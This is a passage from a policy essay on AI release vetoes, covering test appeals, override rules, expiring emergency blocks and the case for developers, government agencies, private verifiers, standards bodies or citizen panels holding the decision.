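An outside reviewer with a security clearance can look at many more. Checking a random 50 would miss all 30 errors only about 4% of the time, and the reviewer could read all 500 if the stakes justified it. The evaluator and the developer should both have to approve the reviewer, since otherwise the evaluator could choose a friend.

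British courts have long used a comparable arrangement in national security cases. A cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the person it concerns, but normally can't discuss the case with that person afterwards. Someone reviewing an AI test under the same restriction could find a wrong answer in the answer key, but might not recognise a fault that only the developer's engineers would understand, such as a scorer that misreads the model's output format. The reviewer should therefore be able to ask those engineers questions that don't reveal the test.

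### Repairs and retests

Once Calder knows why its agent failed, it can repair the agent, for instance by making it ask the user before sending a password anywhere. The university should retest the agent on new tasks, because Calder has seen some of the old ones. It should also repeat a sample of the other tests, because a repair can cause problems elsewhere. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, for example, flagged harmless coding requests more often.

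Calder should have to describe what it changed. Otherwise it could resubmit the same agent until it passed by luck. An agent that leaks in about one task in ten has a slightly better than even chance of passing at least one of five new sets of 58 tasks.

The evaluator needs a deadline as well, because a repaired model stays off the market until someone retests it.

### Challenging the test itself

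Repair is useless if the model was right and the test was wrong. Java's developers have had a procedure for that problem for years, although it could not have helped Apache, whose dispute with Sun was about the test kit's licence. Under Java Community Process' *JCP Procedures* (2019), a challenge works as follows:

1. Whoever leads a specification must set up a first appeals process and describe it in the test kit's documentation.
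2. A developer who is unhappy with the outcome can appeal to the Executive Committee, which has up to 18 members. The committee also receives the test owner's reasons.
3. The committee votes in a ballot that lasts seven days.
4. If the appeal succeeds, the owner has 30 days to correct the test, the specification or the reference software.

Licences for the test kits must also let developers discuss their detailed results in public.

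The first stage of an appeal can be close to self-review. Hibernate's *Appeals Process* covers the tests for Bean Validation, a Java standard for checking data that was led by the software company Red Hat. Developers may challenge a test publicly or privately. Red Hat's appointee answers, and the developer then has 30 days to accept the answer or reopen the matter. If they still disagree, the dispute goes to Red Hat's specification lead or that person's delegate. Only the Executive Committee's vote is a decision made outside Red Hat.

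Jakarta EE, the successor to Java's enterprise edition, limits the grounds for challenging a test. A developer may argue that a test conflicts with the specification, goes beyond it, or works only with one company's software. Arguing that the requirement itself is pointless isn't allowed, because that belongs in the process for changing the specification. Projects should settle challenges within two weeks if they can, since a delay might keep a product off the market.

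AI evaluators could adopt that distinction almost unchanged. Calder could argue that the password test counts harmless logging as a failure, but not that customers' passwords don't matter.

Jakarta EE's rules for unresolved disputes would be dangerous in a safety gate. If a project can't resolve a dispute over a test for a long time, it drops the test by default. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts Jakarta EE, also lets projects choose a procedure under which a challenge can succeed automatically if nobody acts on it. This has caused some unease even for software, and minutes of an April 2025 meeting record a question about whether two weeks of silence was too short (Jakarta EE, 2025).

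Dropping a test for help with nerve agents could do far more harm than dropping a compatibility test, which may let through a program that behaves slightly differently from its competitors. A developer could get the nerve agent test dropped by prolonging the argument or by filing more challenges than the evaluator could answer. For grave hazards, a disputed test should keep blocking release until someone independent rules on it.

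The Java committee's membership wouldn't suit AI either, because Oracle has a permanent seat and other members may compete with the company that is appealing. A competitor such as Northgate should have no vote on Calder's appeal.

### Aducanumab and the difference between advice and a veto

An appeal is a review of whether the result was right, whereas an override means accepting or ignoring the result and making a different decision anyway. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did the latter with aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug.

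Biogen had stopped two large trials early because they seemed likely to fail. A later analysis found a benefit in one but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked a panel of outside advisers whether it was reasonable to treat the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

The vote was only advice, and the FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021. The agency relied on a different argument, which it had not asked the panel to vote on. It argued that the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and that removing it was reasonably likely to help them.

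Three of the advisers resigned. The EU's medicines regulator recommended against approval. In 2022 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. A congressional investigation criticised the FDA's unusually close work with Biogen. In January 2024 Biogen announced it would stop selling the drug, saying it wanted to put its resources into other Alzheimer's treatments.

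The FDA's argument about amyloid had some basis. Lecanemab, which also removes amyloid, modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial and won full approval in 2023. But nobody has shown the same for aducanumab. Few patients ended up taking aducanumab, which a binding vote would have kept off the market.

The FDA answered a different question from the one its advisers had voted on. To prevent the same thing with AI models, an official who overrides a failed test should have to address the fault that the test found. Medicare could still decline to pay after the FDA's approval, but there is no similar later check on an AI model once its developer has published the weights.

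### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns, a power that the FDA's advisers lacked. In September 2024, OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board, led by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee would belong to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and could halt a release even if the model was within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee therefore has a formal veto that doesn't depend on any test.

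There is little public evidence of how the committee has used this power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays until OpenAI took certain precautions, but declined to say whether it ever had, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has never objected or has regularly forced improvements.

| Body | Who can override whom | In which direction | What outsiders learn |
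|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Officials can reject their advisers' vote | Either | The vote and the officials' reasons |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders can reject its recommendations | Either | What OpenAI chooses to publish |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The committee can stop a release that company leaders want | Towards blocking only | Its powers, but not whether it has used them |
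| Java's Executive Committee | The committee can overturn the test owner's decision | Towards passing only | The corrected test |

Of these rules, the FDA's gave advisers the least power but produced the most informative record. Anyone could compare the advisers' vote with the FDA's decision and ask the agency to explain any difference. OpenAI could publish how often its committee had delayed a release, without naming the model or the fault.

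An override that releases a model despite a grave failure should be harder to make than one that holds a model back. At least two people who don't answer to each other should have to agree to the release and publish their written reasons, with dangerous details removed. One official could be enough to hold a model back in an emergency, provided the block expires soon.

### An emergency block that runs out

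A block with no end date lets an official win by doing nothing. Under the following timetable, the official has to keep justifying it.

| Deadline | What must happen for the block to continue |
|---|---|
| At the start | The official names the model version, the kind of release and the suspected hazard |
| Day 1 | The developer receives written reasons, and its cleared staff see the prompts and logs |
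| Day 4 | Evaluators repeat the test with the developer present, and run it on comparable models |
| Day 7 | Someone who didn't make the original finding confirms it, and the official renews the block for a week with reasons |
| Day 14 | A panel with no stake in the outcome hears the developer, and renews the block for up to two weeks while stating what repair would be enough |
| Day 28 | The ordinary reviewers take over, or the block ends |

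If the developer submits a repair, the evaluators must retest the model within three days. The clock stops whenever the developer withholds access, since the developer could otherwise stall until the block lapsed. Fable 5's 19-day suspension would have needed two renewals under these rules.

The timetable is much tighter than the one in the FRONTIER Act, whose provisional orders could last 45 days. It may be too tight for some hazards, since the UK institute's most serious investigations can take several weeks. The panel could renew the block on partial evidence if it explained what was missing.

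Evaluators might miss a deadline and let a hazardous model go on sale. Suppose that 30 out of 100 emergency blocks concern hazardous models, and that officials fail to renew one in ten of those blocks because they are short of staff or badly organised. Three hazardous models are then released by default. Suppose also that the deadlines shorten the other 70 blocks from an average of 60 days to 20. That saves 2,800 days of unjustified blocking, or about 930 days for each hazardous model released.

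That is probably a good exchange if the fault is an agent that occasionally leaks a password, but a terrible one if the model could help someone start an epidemic. These numbers are invented, but no single rule would be right for both cases under any plausible numbers.

For the gravest hazards, a missed deadline should therefore loosen the block instead of ending it. The developer could first give the model to vetted users, whose activity it can monitor. Meanwhile, a named official would have another week to renew the full block or publicly explain why not. Public access would come next, through an app or API, because the developer can still withdraw that access.

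The weights should stay blocked until an official decides. This is hard on a developer that releases its models only as weights, because the official could keep its product off the market indefinitely by never deciding. American courts can already order a federal agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed. The developer should have a similar right to ask a court to order a prompt decision.

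## Who should hold the veto: the case for each candidate

Deadlines and appeals limit whoever holds the veto, but they don't determine who should hold it. Developers, government agencies, private verifiers, standards bodies and the public all have serious supporters, many of whom would gain from the arrangement they recommend.

### Six standards

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two ways of justifying power over other people. Input legitimacy comes from giving them a say, and output legitimacy comes from decisions that work out well for them. Vivien Schmidt, another political scientist, developed the idea of throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether decision-makers explain themselves, answer for what they do and listen to the people affected in the procedure between input and output.

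Scholars often assume that good results can make up for a lack of participation, and that participation can make up for poor results. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) explains that a good procedure can't make up for a lack of either, while a bad one can discredit both. The commerce secretary answered to an elected president, but the June directive against Claude Fable 5 still had this procedural problem because it was issued without explanation.

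A veto holder doesn't have to be elected. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and "Public Interest" in the EU*, relay Scharpf's point that democracies justifiably delegate much to courts, central banks, prosecutors and technical agencies. Scharpf also thought power needs a stronger justification when people's vital interests are at stake. By that standard, a company can decide alone whether its chatbot is too talkative, but it needs a much stronger justification to decide alone whether to release a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

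A veto holder also has to be competent, work quickly enough and answer for its mistakes. The table gives a rough judgment of each candidate. It leaves out results, because nobody can observe what would have happened if someone else had made the decision.

| Candidate | Who has a say | Procedure | Competence | Speed | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Executives and shareholders | Its own rules, which it can rewrite | Highest | Days | The company, if victims can sue it |
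| Government agency | Voters, indirectly | Public law, if officials follow it | Strong on weapons, short of AI experts | Weeks to years | Officials, through courts and elections |
| Licensed private verifiers | The licensing authority and the clients | The terms of the licence | Varies by firm | Weeks | The firm, by losing its licence |
| Standards body | Mostly its members | Committee rules | High | Often years | The body, if someone sues |
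| Public panel | People chosen by lot | Set by the organiser | Low on testing, good on values | Months | Nobody, once the members go home |

### The developer

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues for a federal law that would leave release decisions to developers. The most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend fixes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper".

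Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved customers but said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026), an Associated Press article in Broadband Breakfast.

OpenAI sells the models and was exploring a stock market listing, so delays could cost it a lot of money. Its plan also says that no single company should decide the pace of AI innovation, yet it lets each company decide on its own releases. Still, developers know their models best and can act fastest. OpenAI slowed its own work on Astra without being ordered to.

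Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, objects that an evaluator who can't withhold permission isn't really a gate. Khan accepts that publicity and lawsuits may be enough for most harms, but neither can undo a catastrophe. The deadline also makes the requirement weakest when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI can complete two evaluations in a month and five developers each submit a model, three can go on sale without a completed evaluation. Khan suggests giving the agency a limited extension instead.

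Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent if the harm exceeds what a company would ever pay. Suppose a developer could fix a fault by delaying release a month, which would cost $50 million, while releasing immediately carries a 1% chance of $20 billion in damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so society would want the developer to wait. But if victims could recover only a tenth of their losses, the developer would expect to pay only $20 million, so it would do better to release immediately.

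Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that safety shouldn't depend on which chief executive is in charge. This is a convincing reason to deny developers the final say on catastrophic risks, even though many executives would delay a risky release voluntarily, out of conscience or concern for their reputation. It is not convincing for ordinary faults, because customers can complain or leave.

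OpenAI's position may be shifting. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, even though the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model.

### A government agency

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should hold the veto. He compares AI models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration has to certify. The compulsory tests he proposes would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. Either a government agency or licensed private organisations could run the tests, but the government would have the power to block or withdraw a model.

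Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports and independent evaluation.
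2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
4. The developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also lists optional protections against abuse. The agency might have to ask a court for any penalty, though it could issue temporary orders in cases of imminent danger, which would lapse unless a court upheld them. It might also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and it might be barred from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

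Anthropic would benefit from a law like this. It already does much of the required testing, so the law would impose more new costs on less careful competitors. The revenue and spending thresholds exempt small companies, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic wants to keep newcomers out. But a startup would face all the costs at once when it crossed the thresholds.

If the agency can't act on its own assessment, much of the veto passes to the evaluator. Under that rule, Amazon's report on Fable 5 would not have counted, because Amazon was neither the developer nor an independent evaluator, and the June suspension would not have happened. But if Amazon had found something catastrophic, the agency would have had to wait for an evaluator to confirm it before acting.

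Khan makes a good case for having the government run the tests as well. The usual reason for using private assessors is that the government has too many products to check, but there are only about five leading American developers. The government also has classified information about weapons that private firms would struggle to get. Sexton, of the centre-left think tank Third Way, makes the same point about classified information and wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year. Khan expects the government would find it harder to compete with AI companies' salaries than to pay for computing power.

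The main objection is political interference. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the June directive "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI", according to Just Security. Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got access to new models. Sexton warns that any future administration could use control over releases for purposes unrelated to safety.

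A longer-term danger, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), is that a central regulator would give every group whose income AI threatens, including teachers, lawyers and media companies, one place to lobby against AI.

Anthropic's safeguards would address some of this, because a court could check whether one of the four violations had occurred. They would not stop a president from appointing a compliant director or Congress from underfunding the agency. But Sexton points out that the White House in effect already has a veto. The June directive used export law, which will still exist even if Congress creates no new power, so the realistic choice is between a government veto with rules and one without them.

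Investors worry more about delay. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI czar, argued that America had chosen to win the AI race by supporting innovation and wrote, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* also quotes Paul Kedrosky, another venture capitalist, who called government limits "hugely bearish." Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, credited AI's rapid progress partly to developers constantly overtaking one another. All three had business reasons to want fast releases, the first two as investors and Levie because Box uses other companies' models in its products.

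A fixed delay need not slow progress much, however. If every model waits 30 days for review while its developer works on the next one, each model arrives a month late but the interval between models stays the same. Progress slows if the agency has a growing backlog, or if developers need public feedback to improve the next model. The agency's capacity therefore matters more than whether a review takes three weeks or four.

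### Licensed private verifiers

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, proposed that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. In a later version, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that this would solve two problems at once: governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed requirements, and leaving those requirements to industry puts decisions about values in private hands. The 2023 paper lists OpenAI among Gillian Hadfield's affiliations, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic.

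Ball's version is voluntary and works as follows:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies, each with its own safety standards.
2. A developer may choose one of them, which audits it every year.
3. In return, the developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. The private body can withdraw that protection, and the commission can withdraw the body's licence.

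Ball expects private bodies to adopt new technology faster than a government agency would, and expects competition to stop their rules from getting steadily more expensive. When he wrote the paper, he was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, and at the Mercatus Center, which favours market solutions. He later advised the Trump administration on AI.

A verifier in Ball's scheme can make a release legally riskier but can't stop it. A developer that expects to lose $100 million a year in lawsuits would accept a $20 million audit and a delay costing $50 million in exchange for legal protection. If the delay cost $90 million, it would do better to release the model without that protection. An essay in The Dispatch objects that the scheme depends on unpredictable courts, since developers who could foresee their liability would have less reason to seek protection.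 Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, supports the general idea but sees limits to it if AI becomes transformative or governments start to treat AI as a security matter.

A compulsory scheme would stop developers from opting out. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach, but it leaves the final decision to the commerce secretary. Sexton notes that this brings politics back into the decision, and that verifiers might approve models without real scrutiny because the developers pay them.

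Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, so that developers can't choose the most lenient. That would remove the competition for clients that Ball's argument depends on. Verifiers could instead compete for good ratings, with more work going to those whose findings held up when others repeated their tests. This seems better than either proposal alone, but it needs an agency capable of judging the verifiers. If the government had such an agency, it could run many of the tests itself.

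It is also unclear whether enough qualified verifiers exist. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Hatheway would prefer a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding. She notes that even METR receives computing credits from companies whose models it tests.

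### A standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel those who break them. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites.

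In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) also favours independent standards and audits over a regulator that the White House controls, and argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems for auditors to check.

The companies have the necessary expertise, but they would be regulating themselves and one another. Suppose three members vote by simple majority on how often a model must refuse dangerous requests. Two members' models refuse 97% of the time, and the third's refuses 94%. The two leaders could set the threshold at 96%, citing safety, and keep the third member's model off the market. Competitors readily use such opportunities, as the steel companies and the boiler-parts company did.

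Supporters can reply that the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA and approves most of its rules. An AI body would need a similar supervisor. Khan, discussing industry's part in CAISI's methods, recommends publishing them, having independent experts validate them and leaving the final text to a public body. Otherwise, the law may look neutral while the companies decide what counts as dangerous. With those protections, a standards body would be well suited to developing tests, though it would still be a bad place for companies to vote on a competitor's model.

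### The public

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, calls for AI governance that is representative, transparent and accountable. OpenAI's Sam Altman told an interviewer that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and Austin replies that nobody elected him to make that choice. She cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place.

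The poll shows that people want more control over AI, but most people lack the expertise to judge whether a particular model would help someone make a nerve agent, and the evidence may be too dangerous to publish.

Letting anyone submit tests gives the public some influence, but mainly people who can write tests. Research that Branford and Kraft cite found that elite Western institutions had created most of the 20 popular question-answering benchmarks it examined, and that several of the 20 had too many questions about men or Western places. Choosing people by lot would produce a more representative group, and AI companies have tried several versions of this.

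In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the public's principles. It showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's principles and did about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

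The same year, Meta held discussions about chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In 2025, OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world to judge answers from its models, and compared their judgments with its Model Spec, which describes how the models should behave. The judgments largely matched the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't.

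These exercises show that ordinary people can write usable rules for a chatbot and that companies will adopt some of them. But none gave the participants a vote on whether to release a model, and the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to use.

Public panels can have much more influence when a government commits to responding. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members chosen at random and a judge as chair, discussed the country's abortion ban over five weekends in 2016 and 2017. It recommended a change, and a parliamentary committee then considered its report. In a 2018 referendum, about 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban. The process took a year and a half, which is far too slow to decide on individual AI models but fast enough to set principles that would apply to many of them.

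A panel could, for instance, decide how many times worse it is to release a faulty model than to hold back a sound one. If that ratio is r, a failed test justifies a block when p > 1 / (r + 1), where p is the probability that the model has the fault. If a panel decided that releasing a model that helps with biological weapons was 1,000 times worse than a month's unnecessary delay, officials should block any model with more than about a 0.1% chance of having that fault. If it judged leaked passwords to be only ten times worse than the delay, the limit would be about 9%. Experts would estimate p and the public would choose r. The organisers could still sway a panel by how they described the choice, so it would be sensible to ask two panels separately and compare their answers.

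### Dividing the power

The candidates have different strengths, which is a reason to give them different jobs. Britain does something similar with interest rates: the government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England decides how to meet it. California has a simpler division for AI, described by Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, in which companies design their safety practices and the government verifies them. A release gate could go further:

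| Job | Who does it | What limits their power |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a test | Anyone, including competitors | A proposal blocks nothing |
| Admitting it | An independent body | Its members have no model awaiting a test and don't set the threshold |
| Setting the threshold | A public authority, after hearing a citizens' panel | It must do so before anyone tests the model |
| Running and scoring | Accredited evaluators, assigned at random | A second evaluator can repeat the test |
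| Deciding | A named official | The official must publish reasons, and the developer can appeal |

Under this division, Amazon could only have proposed its test of Fable 5, and someone else would have run and scored it.

But every extra job is another chance to miss a hazard. Someone has to propose the right test, and the others have to accept it into the suite, set a sensible threshold, run the test properly and act on the result. If each of these five jobs goes right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the gate stops only 0.9^5, or 59%, of faulty models. To stop 90% of them, each job would have to go right about 98% of the time.

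The official should therefore be able to hold a model back briefly because of evidence from outside the suite. If this power caught half of the faulty models that the normal process missed, the gate would stop about 80% of all faulty models. The power would also restore some of the discretion that caused trouble in June, so the emergency timetable should apply to these holds.

Dividing the jobs should cause less delay than their number suggests, because the independent body and the public authority can finish most of their work before a developer submits a model. Only the testing and the decision would remain. If testing matched the pace of Britain's AI Security Institute and the decision took a week, most reviews would take two to five weeks, and serious cases would take longer.

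Blurred responsibility is harder to avoid. Suppose a model passes and then helps someone attack a hospital's computers. Everyone involved could truthfully defend themselves: the evaluators ran every test correctly, the independent body received no proposal for a test of hospital equipment, and the public authority's thresholds had been public for months. A public record of who made each choice would help investigators find the weak point, but the official who signed the release should still have to answer for it.

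That official will probably be too cautious. If a released model causes a disaster, everybody will know who approved it, whereas few people will notice the harm from blocking a useful one. An annual review of blocked models, by people outside the official's agency, would make unnecessary blocks more visible. The official also needs protection from the White House. A fixed term might help a little, and requiring the official to go to court for a long block would help more, because a judge would see the evidence.

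The full system would be too elaborate for faults that developers can easily fix after release. It makes more sense for the few hazards that could kill many people, and for releases of model weights.

### Open-weight and foreign models

A national veto would have little effect on open-weight models once they are released. Anthropic's framework would let an agency restrict a model already in use, but that works only until people download the weights. Khan points out that the developer also can't observe incidents after that, so a duty to report them would mostly fail.

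A government can still stop companies in its territory from selling a foreign model it considers dangerous or running it in their data centres. It can also refuse to use the model, and OpenAI's plan would bar American federal agencies from using frontier systems that hadn't gone through a recognised safety evaluation. These measures would affect law-abiding businesses much more than an attacker with a downloaded copy.

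Blocking a domestic model does little to stop attackers if an equally dangerous one is already available to download, and it still deprives legitimate users of the model. A block is more useful when the domestic model is ahead, because it gives defenders time to repair their software. Axios reported in June that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones on cybersecurity. By October, however, Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind the leaders. With that lead, holding back the most capable hacking model could give defenders about half a year, though they would have to use that time well, probably by getting early access to the model themselves. A government should reconsider each block when a comparable model appears abroad, and should check that it is comparable rather than take the developer's word for it.

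A national veto also affects people who have no vote in the country that uses it. According to Just Security, the US government insisted in a national security memorandum in early June that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which government personnel depended. A week later, it made Anthropic cut off foreign users, including allies who relied on the company's models to find flaws in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight".

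Giving every affected country a veto over worldwide release could block many sound models. If ten countries each wrongly blocked 5% of sound models, and their errors were independent, only about 60% of sound models would get through. Ball suggests that private verifiers could work across borders more easily than governments can. Countries could also share test results but make their own decisions about access, so that one country's mistake wouldn't block a model everywhere. That would work for models that developers run on their own servers, but not for open weights, because one country's decision to allow publication would make them available everywhere.
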